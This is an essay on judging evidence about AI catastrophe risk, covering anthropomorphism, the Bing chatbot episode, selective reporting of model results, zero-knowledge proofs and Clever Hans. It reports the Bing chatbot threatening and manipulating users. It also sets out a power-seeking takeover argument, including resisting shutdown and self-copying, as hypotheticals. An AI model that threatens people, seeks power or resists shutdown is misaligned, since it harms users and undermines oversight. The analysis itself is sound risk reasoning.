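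Ordinary changes of mood break the rule too. On some days Carlsmith can't see how things could go well with AI, and on others the argument for catastrophe strikes him as suspiciously specific. He gives no figures, but suppose someone's estimate of the risk swings between 10% and 40%. By the rule, when she is at 10% she should think she has at most a one in four chance of reaching 40%. Coming back down raises her credence in safety from 60% to 90%, which should have at most a two in three chance. The probability of three such round trips should then be at most 1 in 216, yet a worried person could easily make them in a month.

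Grace suggested to him that people may be able to keep only part of their evidence in mind at once, so their estimate depends on which part they are thinking about. If that is right, a vivid experience can improve an estimate without adding any evidence. The woman may have said 5% while forgetting half of what she had read about how fast the models were improving, and the evening may have reminded her of it. The excitement could equally have made her forget whatever had reassured her before. To find out which happened, she could list the considerations on both sides once she has calmed down, and see whether 15% still seems right given all of them.

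Carlsmith doesn't want people to keep an old estimate just to be consistent. If a sceptic who once said one in five million now finds 20% more sensible, he thinks she should say "oops" and not lower the new figure to bring it closer to the old one. This is also a problem for the critic who tells the woman to go back to 5%. If she worked that figure out carefully, it makes sense to return to it once she decides that the evening misled her. But if it was just the first number that came to mind, she has no more reason to trust it than the 15%, and she will have to estimate again.

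## When seeing a human mind in the machine distorts an estimate

Vividness makes a belief feel stronger. Anthropomorphism can also add the belief, possibly false, that the machine has wants or feelings of its own. Someone who reasons "it talks like a person, so it is dangerous" could be inferring that the machine is competent, that it wants things, or that it is hostile. Fluent talk is fair evidence of some kinds of competence, but poor evidence of wants and even poorer evidence of hostility.

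### The Bing chatbot

In February 2023 Microsoft gave selected testers access to a chatbot in its Bing search engine, built on a language model from OpenAI. One tester, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, described a two-hour conversation with it in *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023). The chatbot wrote that it wanted to be free, powerful and alive. Later it said that it loved him and insisted that he didn't love his wife. When he tried to change the subject by asking for help with buying a rake, it gave him some advice and then went back to writing about love.

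Other testers received threats. According to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter*, the chatbot told Marvin von Hagen, a student who had posted its apparent rules online, that he was a "potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". It told the philosopher Seth Lazar, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you", and then the messages disappeared.

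Roose had trouble sleeping afterwards, and the conversation changed his view of AI. He had thought that factual errors were the biggest problem with chatbots. Now he worried more that they would learn to influence people, and might eventually carry out dangerous acts themselves. He knew that such models predict the next word, and he had rolled his eyes at Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who claimed that one of the company's models was sentient.

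### From fluent talk to competence

Fluent talk about medicine is decent evidence that a person knows medicine, because most people who can talk like doctors learned to by studying it. A language model learns how doctors' sentences usually go, so it can sound as sure when it is wrong as when it is right. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, give the example of a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup. It may say that France are the champions as confidently as it says that Paris is the capital of France. People seem to miss this. *The Embodied Hijack*, a review of how people respond to AI, cites research in which users took fluent output as a sign of understanding even when the model's behaviour on unfamiliar tasks suggested otherwise.

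The content of the talk is better evidence. A model is more likely to answer a new problem correctly if it can solve such problems than if it can't, whether or not it has a mind. The forum post *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm* mixes the two kinds of evidence. Its author was alarmed because Bing had handled a tricky question that he thought most children would get wrong, and also because the character it presented seemed "extremely suspicious". Bing's answer would still be evidence of ability if the chatbot had no character.

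Roose's conversation is also some direct evidence that chatbots can affect people, since one kept an experienced technology reporter awake at night using only text. His worry about influence therefore has some support even if the program felt nothing for him.

### From fluent talk to wants

People usually say "I want to be free" because they want to be free. Shanahan and colleagues explain such statements differently when they come from a chatbot. A language model continues a text the way human writing would probably continue, and human writing is full of rejected lovers and of machines that turn on people to protect themselves. The researchers say a suitable conversation can lead a chatbot to play either part.

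The transcript of Roose's conversation fits this explanation well in one respect. Early on, he asked the chatbot whether there were any rules it wished it could change, and it said no. Later he brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of the personality that people repress, and asked it to describe its own and be as unfiltered as possible. The chatbot warned that this was "not the real me", then wrote that it wanted to break its rules. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, said that long chats had confused the model and that it sometimes reflected the tone of the questions. A program without wants, trained on the same text and given the same request, would probably have produced nearly the same answer, so the answer's likelihood ratio as evidence of a desire for freedom is close to one.

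The declarations of love are harder to explain, because Roose hadn't asked for them and tried to stop them. Role-play can explain them, but it could have explained almost any other turn in the conversation too, since novels contain nearly every kind of character. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that he didn't know why the declarations had appeared. Nobody had used the role-play idea to predict this conversation, but we should still prefer it to real love as an explanation because of what we know about the model's training.

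Shanahan and colleagues describe a game that suggests a better test. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and tries to guess it in twenty questions. When the user gives up, the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits, so it can't have settled on one at the start. Researchers could test stated wants the same way, regenerating the reply many times and starting from many different conversations. A "want" that appears only after questions about a hidden self is probably part of a story. If the system kept working towards the same result whatever the topic, in its actions as well as its words, that would be much better evidence that it has something like a goal.

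None of this rules out machine minds. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that human-like dialogue alone is not enough to show that current models have experiences, but leaves open whether some artificial system could have them.

### From threats to hostility

People take a written threat seriously because someone who writes one is usually angry and may be able to carry it out. Bing's chatbot could not have hacked anyone at the time because, as Roose pointed out, it could only talk about such things. Stories about AI contain many threatening machines, so one would expect a model that had learned from them to produce roughly these threats, even with no ill will towards Lazar.

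The threats are better evidence about Microsoft. The company had released a product that threatened its customers, which it certainly hadn't intended. 80,000 Hours' *What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk* (2023) concludes that we can learn a little from the episode about how careful large corporations will be. Connor Leahy, the head of the AI safety company Conjecture, told TIME that it makes little sense to ask whether such systems are malevolent. He worried because their makers can't set limits on what they do.

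Holden Karnofsky, who has written at length about catastrophic risk from AI, reached a similar view. He had no access to the chatbot and relied on articles and tweets, so he wasn't swayed by talking to it. In *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?*, he guessed that it was "acting out a kind of story" and saw no sign that it could itself cause a global catastrophe. He was disturbed instead that companies were racing to build larger systems when nobody could explain why this one behaved as it did.

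This evidence is fairly weak. Microsoft soon limited chats to five exchanges per session, and Karnofsky expected the odd behaviour to become rarer. But he warned that such improvements could give false reassurance, and limiting the length of chats does not change the model that produced the threats.

The role-play explanation is also less comforting than it sounds, because a program that plays a rogue AI and has access to someone's email account can still send real emails. Shanahan and colleagues accept that the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look "a little moot" once a program can send emails or use other tools.

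### What the argument for catastrophe assumes

Anthropomorphism matters less to the main argument for catastrophe than one might expect from the Bing episode. Hinton gave a short version of that argument when he said that control is a useful subgoal for almost any purpose. In full, it goes roughly like this:

1. People will build AI systems that outdo them at planning, persuasion and research.
2. Some of these systems will pursue goals, meaning that they select actions by their likely results and try another way when one fails.
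3. Some of these goals will differ from what people want, and developers won't notice or correct the difference in time.
4. Power, such as money, computing capacity or protection against a shutdown, helps with most goals.
5. So some of these systems will try to gain power at people's expense, and they may succeed.

None of the premises is about feelings. A chess program guards its queen without being afraid of losing it, because it wins more often from positions where it still has one, and its lack of fear doesn't make it easier to beat. Likewise, a system could resist a shutdown because it can't finish its task once it is off, even if it doesn't value its own existence. Anil Seth was therefore consistent in denying that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in had feelings while still taking the incident seriously.

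The first premise doesn't require goals either, since a very capable system might only answer questions, but the next three premises do. If a system has no goals, it can't have goals that differ from ours, and power is of no use to it. A critic could therefore seriously weaken the argument by showing that very capable systems are unlikely to pursue goals, but not by showing that AI systems have no feelings.

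Critics can reply that "goal" is a word for something in human minds. Shanahan and colleagues think it inappropriate to ascribe goals to a dialogue agent, their term for a chatbot. The obvious answer is to define the word by behaviour, as the second premise does. AI researchers already define "agent" this way, as software that continually takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) concedes that when an assistant makes plans and carries them out by buying things and sending emails, there is little difference between role play and the real thing. It does not extend this to a professed desire for self-preservation, on the grounds that such an agent has no self worth preserving. But the argument for catastrophe only requires that the system act in ways that keep it running.

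The critics still have a good point, because a definition based on behaviour can be too easy to meet. A thermostat comes close to having a goal in this sense, and nobody expects it to seek power. The fourth premise is worrying only if a system keeps the same aim for a long time and across many situations, and can work out that power would help. A system can have a goal without having an aim like that, though people may assume otherwise because they have many such aims themselves. The chatbots that Shanahan and colleagues describe don't even commit to one character. Companies may well build systems with lasting aims, since a program that can finish a month-long project would be valuable, but whether they will depends on engineering and business, not on whether we describe today's systems as "pursuing goals".

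### Seeing a mind can raise fear or trust

Recent experiments give only limited support to the idea that people who see a mind in a machine become more afraid of it, though critics of AI alarm usually assume this.

*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 2,702 American adults. Participants read about an imaginary AI assistant called Corion. Some read that it could switch itself on and change its own goals, and some read that it had moods and felt pleasure in a cool breeze. Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that AI in general may harm people.

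Reading that Corion acted independently raised these ratings in all three experiments that tested it. The effect was 0.28 standard deviations, or about half a point on a seven-point scale, in the smallest experiment, and roughly 0.24 and 0.11 standard deviations in the two larger ones. Reading that Corion had feelings raised the ratings by 0.32 standard deviations in one experiment but had no significant effect in the two larger ones.

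These participants seem to have reacted more consistently to a machine's independence than to its feelings, as they should if the argument for catastrophe is right. They may not have been biased at all, since Pauketat and colleagues had told them as a fact that Corion set its own goals, and a machine that does so may well be more dangerous. Bing's testers weren't told this about Bing and had to judge from what it wrote.

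In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries chat live about everyday subjects with different versions of a chatbot. The most human-like version had a name, a human emoji, a variable response speed and a warm manner, while the least human-like one was neutral and factual. People rated the most human-like version 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale from machine-like to human-like. They did not rate it as significantly more intelligent, competent or conscious.

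Participants also played a game in which they could entrust points to the chatbot. They gave the two versions almost exactly the same amount (a difference of 0.002 standard deviations), and the results were precise enough to rule out a difference of 0.2. The effect may differ between countries. People in Brazil reported more trust in the human-like chatbot, whereas people in Japan reported less trust in one of the partly human-like versions. These findings are tentative because only about 100 people in each country used each version.

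An earlier survey by the same researchers is a reason for some caution about what "seeing a mind" means. In a sample of 1,100 people from ten countries, 75% rated a chatbot as conscious when asked directly about consciousness. When they described in their own words what made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, while 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation.

How often people follow a chatbot's advice seems to depend on which mental capacities they attribute to it. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 Americans which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. Participants could change their answer after seeing one that supposedly came from ChatGPT. Those who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence followed its advice more often, and those who credited it with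 more capacity for feelings followed it somewhat less.

Participants who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they were, if anything, slightly less likely to take its advice (−0.10). The study measured existing beliefs without changing them, so it can't show that seeing feelings in a machine causes distrust.

None of these studies measured people's estimates of the probability of catastrophe, so they can't be used to calculate how much to correct an estimate. They do suggest that the correction need not be downward. Hinton reported a tendency to believe GPT-4's answers. Someone who spends months with a chatbot that seems patient and considerate may conclude that AI means well, which is no better supported than the belief that Bing was hostile. Developers train chatbots to be polite, so a chatbot would produce kind words whether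 or not it meant well.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that such a person estimated the risk at 10%, then lowered it to 4% only because the chatbot seemed kind. Once she discounts that impression, she should return to 10%, an upward revision that Vavova's principle allows. A critic who discounts only frightening impressions will push estimates down regardless of the evidence.

### Refusing to credit a machine

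People can also make the opposite error and deny that a machine has an ability just because it is a machine. Pauketat and colleagues mention an "AI effect", in which people try to distinguish humans from advanced AI systems that share human attributes. If a program's plan for breaking into a computer works, the computer's owner has the same problem as if a person had made the plan, even though someone may say that the program can't really plan because it only predicts words.

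One check is to imagine that an unknown contractor had produced the same work. If it would be evidence of the contractor's skill, it should also be evidence of the machine's, unless there is reason to think the machine got the result some other way. For example, a model may have seen the answer during training, whereas a human contractor is less likely to have memorised it. Researchers can deal with this by setting problems that nobody had written down before the training ended. Training on human text is therefore a good reason to dismiss a model's statement that it longs for freedom, but a much weaker reason to dismiss its correct solution to a new problem.

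### Restating the reason without mental words

A person can check her change in belief for anthropomorphism by writing down her reason for it, replacing every mental word with a description of what the system did, and seeing how well the reason still supports the change. "Bing wanted to be free" becomes "after a request to describe a hidden self, the program produced sentences like those of machines in fiction", which supports almost nothing. "Bing threatened a philosopher" becomes "a company released a program that produced threats it had not intended", which is still weak evidence that developers may fail to control their systems. Hinton's amazement that ChatGPT understood his joke becomes "the program explained a new joke after one hint", which keeps most of its value as evidence of ability.

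Reassuring reasons should also be restated without assuming a human mind. "The chatbot cares about people" becomes "the program has produced considerate sentences in my conversations with it". That is weak evidence of what it would do with a bank account and a difficult task.

The test has limits. Mental words can be useful shorthand, and a restatement without them may lose real information. "It deceived the user" can stand for a pattern in which a program gives false answers mainly when they help it complete its task. But if that pattern exists, someone can describe it and check for it. If nobody can say what the system did, the argument probably depended on the word "deceived" alone. The test also won't catch other mistakes, such as describing a system's behaviour in mechanical terms but exaggerating what it implies about future systems.

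Suppose a woman raises her AI risk estimate from 5% to 15% because a model "understood what I was after and was desperate to get out". Without words like "understood" and "desperate", her reason is that the model completed a vaguely described task and produced sentences about escape when she asked about its situation. If she had already read that it could handle vague instructions, the first part gives her no new evidence, and a model trained on fiction would probably write about escape anyway. She would have had a much stronger reason if the model had copied itself to another computer without being instructed to, and she could have stated that reason without describing the model's mind.

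## What questioning a model yourself can show that a report cannot

Questioning a model yourself can supply evidence that is hard to get in any other way, though it might seem to teach you nothing you couldn't have read. A reason for changing a risk estimate, stated without words like "understood" or "wanted", is a description of what a system did, and anyone can write such a description down. People who urge others to try a new model are partly talking about the realization that Carlsmith described, which need not add any evidence.

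Interactive probing means questioning a model oneself and choosing each question in light of earlier answers. Reports may leave out much of what a person learns this way, but a careful one includes the failures, the number of attempts and the exact wording of each question. Even then, a reader who thinks of a new question can't put it to the model through the report, and she can't be sure from its contents alone that the writer didn't pick the examples to impress her.

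### Who picked the questions

Suppose a company publishes five hard problems that its model solved, without mentioning that the model tried 100. If the model solves 90% of such problems, it was almost certain to solve at least five. If it solves only 20%, it would be expected to solve about 20, and the chance of at least five is still above 99.999%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about one, so the five published successes barely help a reader tell which kind of model it is.

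Suppose the reader makes up five problems and gives each to the model once, and it solves them all. A model that solves 90% of such problems would do this with probability 0.9^5, or about 59%, and one that solves 20% would do it with probability 0.2^5, or 0.032%. The likelihood ratio is about 1,845. Even if she had thought the 90% rate a thousand times less probable than the 20% rate, she should now think it nearly twice as probable.

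This calculation assumes the results on the five problems are independent. If all five are versions of the same puzzle, the model may get them all right or all wrong, and the ratio could be as low as 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. Five successes are also much weaker evidence when the models being compared are closer in ability. They favour a model that solves 90% of such problems over one that solves 60% by a ratio of only about 7.6.

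Selected successes still count against the possibility that the model almost never succeeds. A model that solved 2% of the problems would produce five or more successes in 100 attempts only about 5% of the time. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett quotes Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, who compares people who overlook this to someone who calls a chess-playing horse unimpressive because it wins only three games in ten. Three wins show that the horse can play chess, but if its owner never mentioned the losses, they wouldn't show that it usually wins.

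A report of five successes would be as good as the reader's own test if she could be sure that nobody had selected them, but even a small doubt greatly weakens it. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the writer picked the five from a long list of attempts. She would then expect such a report about 63% of the time from a 90% model and about 10% of the time from a 20% model, so the ratio falls from 1,845 to about 6. With only a 1% doubt, the ratio is still no more than 58. She can remove the doubt by choosing the questions herself.

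The economist Bryan Caplan had a doubt of this kind. When ChatGPT scored 31 out of 100, a D, on his labour economics midterm, he wrote that the result reinforced his suspicion that AI enthusiasts "cherry-pick the best AI output". He bet Matthew Barnett that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. Three months later, Caplan reported in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that GPT-4 had scored 73, an A, on the same midterm. He said he would have expected a C that year and a B in three years.

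Caplan later wrote of GPT-4 that he had "seen it with my own eyes", but one of his readers, Collin Gray, had put the exam questions to the model. The result was convincing because Caplan had written the exam before anyone knew how GPT-4 would do on it. He didn't need the vividness of a live conversation to learn what he did.

### Questions the model can't have seen

Caplan first explained GPT-4's A by supposing that his exam had got into its training data, since he had blogged about the midterm in January. Friends assured him that GPT-4 had no new training data, but he tested the explanation anyway. In April 2023 he gave GPT-4 an exam from a course he had never taught before. GPT-4 earned an A and the highest score in the class, according to *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*.

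Aaronson took a similar precaution in *GPT-4 gets a B on my quantum computing final exam!*, checking that nobody had posted his 2019 final on the public internet before he gave it to GPT-4. The model scored 69 out of 100, against a student average of 74.4.

In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on new tasks that they improvised, such as drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language that people mostly use for diagrams in scientific papers. They argued against relying on standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, because they had to assume that the model might have been trained on them. Benchmarks also seemed too narrow for a system that could attempt almost any task. The researchers admitted that their own approach was subjective and informal.

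Someone who questions a model herself can always write a new problem. Published problems become less useful as tests because later models may have trained on them. In the summer of 2023, Davis and Aaronson tested GPT-4 on 105 original problems in science and mathematics (*Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter Plug-ins*, 2023). When a follow-up study gave the same problems to OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, the project's website had been up for a year. A new problem also has to differ in more than its wording. Changing the names and numbers in a textbook problem tests very little, because the problem still follows a familiar pattern.

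### Follow-up questions

One of Aaronson's true-or-false questions was about how often two players can win a certain game without quantum effects. GPT-4 correctly answered "True" and then explained a different theorem, about why nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Aaronson gave it the point, as he would have for a student, and noted that the explanation was nonsense.

Someone who knows nothing about a subject has an even chance of getting a true-or-false question right, and someone who knows it well is at most twice as likely to do so. Asking "why?" is a much harder test. When Caplan asked for an explanation too, he gave 2 points for the right answer and 8 for the explanation. GPT-4 got only 3 out of 10 on his question about whether licensing car mechanics would raise their wages, because it failed to apply basic supply and demand. But luck doesn't explain its results on the true-or-false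 questions in Aaronson's exam. It got 17 of the 20 right, and someone guessing would do at least that well only about once in 780 attempts.

The best follow-up questions change the task so that a memorised answer or a lucky phrase would no longer work. Bubeck and colleagues deleted the horn from the code for GPT-4's drawing of a unicorn and asked the model to put it back. It attached the horn to the head, which it could hardly have done without some way of telling which lines of code drew the head.

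However, a follow-up question can reveal the answer. Hinton gave ChatGPT a hint when he pointed out the space before "moron" in his joke about Fox News, so its second explanation was weaker evidence than the same explanation would have been without the hint. Aaronson later showed GPT-4 the graders' comments on one of its answers and asked whether it wanted to argue for a higher grade. It admitted its mistakes and asked for three more points, but the admission shows little because the comments had listed the mistakes.

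By September 2025, Aaronson was using follow-ups with GPT-5 in his own research (quoted in Willison, 2025). When the model made an error, he told it how he knew it was wrong, and after a few rounds it gave him something better. This is good evidence of what an expert and a model can do together, but weaker evidence of what the model could have done alone.

### How far an ability extends

Two days after Caplan announced the result of his second exam, The Big Questions' *GPT-4 Fails Economics* (2023) reported that GPT-4 had scored 4 out of 90 on another economics exam, with questions from recent finals in a second-year course at the University of Rochester. Two economists had tested the same model on their own questions in the same week, and one could have concluded that it was better than all his students while the other could have concluded that it knew almost no economics.

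Both results can be accurate if the exams required different skills. Someone questioning a model can switch to another kind of task and look for where it starts to fail, whereas a reader is limited to the tasks in the report. This matters for AI risk because the argument for catastrophe assumes systems that outdo people at several things, including planning, persuasion and research, and a high score on one exam is weak evidence of such broad ability.

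But one person's questioning is limited too. Caplan could grade answers about labour economics, but might have had trouble grading Aaronson's exam. A person at home can't safely test whether a model can break into a company's network. She will also usually miss rare failures, since a model that goes wrong 1% of the time will answer five questions correctly about 95% of the time. She needs reports by people with more time and better equipment for all of these.

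### Evidence that convinces only the questioner

Cryptographers have studied proofs that convince the person asking the questions and nobody else. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) compared a proof in a book with one that a lecturer explains in class. They said the book is harder to write because the writer has to answer every possible question in advance. In their interactive proofs, a "prover" tries to convince a "verifier", who chooses her questions partly by flipping coins. Vadhan (2007) explains in *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge* that a zero-knowledge proof is an interactive proof from which the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true.

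Quisquater, Guillou and Berson, in *How to Explain Zero-Knowledge Protocols to Your Children*, illustrate the idea with a cave. Its entrance forks into two passages, and a hidden door connects their far ends. Mick Ali claims to know the magic words that open the door, but he doesn't want to reveal them. He walks into one passage while a television reporter waits outside. The reporter then walks to the fork, flips a coin, and calls out which passage Mick should come out of. Mick can always obey if he knows the words, but otherwise he can obey only when he is already in the right passage, which is half the time.

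They repeat this forty times, and Mick succeeds every time. Someone who didn't know the words would have about one chance in a trillion of doing that, so the reporter can be practically certain that Mick knows them.

A jealous reporter from another network then films an actor who looks like Mick and doesn't know the words. About half of the scenes fail, and the reporter cuts them. When the two tapes end up in court, the judges can't tell which is genuine. The likelihood ratio is one for them, because a tape of forty successes would exist whether or not the man in it knew the secret. Quisquater and colleagues add that the reporter could have avoided the editing by agreeing on the forty "random" choices with the actor beforehand, so even an uncut tape wouldn't prove that the man in it knew the secret.

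The mathematical versions rely on the same trick. For example, 3 is not a square in the arithmetic of remainders after division by 7, because the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 leave only the remainders 1, 2 and 4. Suppose a prover wants to convince a verifier of this without giving his reasons. The verifier secretly flips a coin. On heads she sends him a random square, and on tails she sends him a random square multiplied by 3. If 3 isn't a square, the second kind of number never is either, so he can always tell how the coin landed. If 3 were a square, both kinds would look alike and he could only guess. A liar would have less than one chance in a million of guessing right 20 times in a row.

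Anyone can check the squares for 7, but nobody knows a quick way to check them for certain very large numbers, so in those cases the verifier needs the prover. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that she needs to trust only her own coin, not the prover, as long as she hides the result from him. Similarly, a company can prepare its model for a famous benchmark, but not for a particular question that a user hasn't thought of yet.

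*The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) defines a proof as zero-knowledge if the verifier could have produced the whole conversation by herself, given only that the claim is true. A transcript of such a proof is therefore no use to outsiders, because they can't tell whether a prover took part at all.

A woman who has asked a chatbot five questions of her own is in the position of the first reporter. A friend who sees her screenshots is in the position of the judges, as are the readers of *Sparks*. Bubeck and colleagues could ask an early version of GPT-4 whatever they liked, but their readers saw the examples the researchers had selected and couldn't question that version themselves. The researchers' employer, Microsoft, had also invested heavily in OpenAI. The same evidence may have given the researchers good reason to be impressed and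 their readers much less.

Critics of AI alarm are often outsiders in this sense too. Hinton's exchange about Fox News looks like weak evidence for a change of view, but readers of his *New Yorker* profile see only that exchange and don't know how many others he had. A critic can fairly say that the exchange shouldn't persuade other people, but can't infer from it that the rest of Hinton's conversations gave him no better evidence.

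### Making a private test public

A chat with a model differs from the cave scene in several ways, most of which help outsiders. Only people who saw the coin land can learn anything from Mick's choice of exit, but outsiders can learn something from a model's answer alone. If the answer correctly solves a very hard problem, any expert can check it, and a faker would have had to solve the problem first. Outsiders still need a trustworthy record of the session to establish that the *model* found the solution.

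Aaronson's exam shows that readers can check and correct a result when the record is detailed enough. He published the questions, GPT-4's answers and the graders' comments. The exam dated from 2019, so he couldn't have written it to suit GPT-4. On a question that asked for a quantum circuit, GPT-4's first answer earned 1 point out of 5. When he reworded the instructions, it gave an explanation that was almost entirely correct, but he still counted the first answer. Because he had published the full answers rather than a few screenshots, readers were able to notice that GPT-4 had received full marks for a wrong answer to another question, and its total dropped from 73 to 69.

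Fixing the questions in advance doesn't remove every chance to select. *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (Easwaran 2009) discusses this problem in a test of whether a large number is prime. A mathematician picks smaller numbers at random and does a quick calculation with each. A prime passes every time, while a number that isn't prime passes for at most a quarter of the possible picks. A number that isn't prime therefore has less than one chance in a million of passing with ten random picks. But when she publishes her ten picks, a reader can't tell whether she chose them at random or collected ten she knew would pass.

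Easwaran considers making everyone use the same list of picks, perhaps taken from the digits of pi. This would stop someone from choosing picks to suit her number, but if several numbers would serve her purpose, she could still choose one that gives the result she wants with those picks. Likewise, a company required to use a fixed exam could test ten versions of a model and report only the best one.

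The simplest remedy is for readers to run the test themselves. Jackson (2009), in *Randomized Arguments are Transferable*, replied to Easwaran that a mathematician doesn't need to prove that her picks were random. She can tell readers which test she used, and they can make their own picks until they are satisfied. Easwaran had anticipated this reply and said that the reader then receives a way of getting new evidence, not the original proof. This distinction hardly matters for a risk estimate. A doubtful reader can ask a publicly available model five questions of her own.

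The reporter in the cave, though, knows that someone without the secret succeeds exactly half the time. Nobody, whether outsider or questioner, knows how often a model with little real ability would answer a particular new question correctly, so the 20% in the calculation above was a guess. Easwaran contrasts the test for primes with the evidence for Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have checked millions of cases without finding an exception, but they can't say how probable that would be if the conjecture were false, and questioning a chatbot has a similar problem.

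### Faults in published scores

A report can mislead without hiding any failures, because a model's ranking depends on whom it is compared with as well as on its answers. OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had reached the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for American lawyers. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that this ranking was too high. It was roughly accurate only in comparison with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed the previous July and scored well below the usual standard.

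In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of programming problems. The audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which would make their scores too high. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, which made scores too low. Those 138 were a little over a quarter of the benchmark, so at least 16% of all its problems had faulty tests. A reader who knew only a model's score couldn't tell which error was larger.

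A score can also depend on the software around the model. GPT-4 was weakest on the calculation questions in Aaronson's exam, where it often identified the right kind of calculation but made mistakes carrying it out. Aaronson hadn't connected it to Wolfram Alpha, a program that does mathematics, and thought this might have improved its performance. Someone who tries a model in a chat window may have a different set-up from the testers, so her results may not match the published ones.

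### The dispute over "Something Big Is Happening"

In February 2026 Matt Shumer, the head of the startup OthersideAI, published "Something Big Is Happening", an essay for friends and family who kept asking him what was going on with AI. It spread quickly, and Fast Company described reactions from "Send this to everyone you care about" to "I don't buy this at all." Shumer wrote that one new model had shown something that "felt, for the first time, like judgment". The encyclopedia entry *Something Big Is Happening* quotes him telling CNBC that his core message was for working people to start experimenting with AI tools so they could understand what was coming.

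In his essay on AI, Matt Shumer described telling an AI what to build, walking away, and coming back to finished work. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the essay "weaponized hype". In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, Marcus complained that it gave no data and was especially weak on reliability. Pavón objected in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that the evidence was almost entirely personal.

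Marcus and Pavón were right about the essay as a report, because Shumer chose the stories and his readers couldn't know how many times he had come back to failed work. But Shumer also told them to try the models for themselves, which is Jackson's remedy, and this advice doesn't depend on trusting him. A reader who tries new problems from her own job may well get better evidence of how the models handle those problems than the essay gives. She is less likely to settle Marcus's point about reliability, because she would have to keep count over a few hundred tasks to tell a model that fails one time in 20 from one that fails one time in 100.

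### From a model's ability to the risk

The ratio of 1,845 was for a claim about how many problems a model solves. The ratio for a claim about catastrophe is bound to be far smaller, because a very capable model might never cause one.

The woman whose estimate went from 5% to 15% had already read the published test results, but her evening with the model could still have given her new evidence if she had doubted them. Suppose she had thought it equally likely that the model solves 90% of such problems, as the results reported, and that it solves only 20%. If it had then solved five out of five new problems that she wrote herself, she would have become almost certain that the results were accurate.

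But her 5% was already the average of the risks she saw in those two cases. If she had put the risk at 6% with accurate results and 4% otherwise, her estimate should now rise to 6%. It could rise to 10% at most, and only if she had thought there was no risk unless the results were accurate, because half of 10% is 5%. So she can't justify 15% by the number of problems the model solved. She would need to have learned something else that evening, such as that the model could do a kind of task the published tests hadn't covered.

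## How questioning a model misleads the questioner

Someone who writes her own questions doesn't have to worry that a company picked them to make its model look good. But she can give away the answer without noticing, as the owner of the horse Clever Hans did.

### Clever Hans

In the early 1900s a German schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse called Hans that seemed to read, spell and do arithmetic, tapping out its answers with a hoof. A commission of thirteen people found no trick. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes the experiments he then ran. He alternated trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did.

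Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number, but in only 8% of 49 trials when nobody knew it. In another test, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number in the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the sum. He got 3 out of 31 right, compared with 29 out of 31 when the men knew the answer.

Hans also needed to see the questioner. With large blinders on, he answered correctly in 89% of the trials where he could still see the person asking, and in only 2 of the 35 where he certainly couldn't. Pfungst eventually found the signal by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten bent forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Other questioners made the same movements without meaning to. Pfungst did too, and people who didn't know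 what to look for never noticed, however closely they watched him.

Suppose a horse that could read numbers would be right 98% of the time, whether or not anyone else knew the answer. Hans did just as well by watching people who knew it, so his correct answers in those trials were equally likely whether or not he could read, which is a likelihood ratio of one. Von Osten could have collected thousands of them without learning which was true. But when nobody knew the number, Hans was wrong in 92% of trials, and a horse that could read would be wrong in 2%. A single wrong answer in those trials therefore favoured the view that Hans couldn't read by 46 to 1.

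Von Osten did run his own tests. He believed that Hans could hear questions he only thought, so he tried blocking the supposed sound, for instance by holding a placard in front of his mouth. Hans got 19 of those 20 trials wrong, but made no mistakes in 28 trials where von Osten thought the sound could get through. When Pfungst repeated the experiment, he got some correct answers with the "sound" blocked, and found that he didn't need to think the question at all. Presumably von Osten's posture had changed when he expected the horse to fail. Although von Osten had a comparison group and a clear prediction, his tests only confirmed what he already believed.

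### Leading questions

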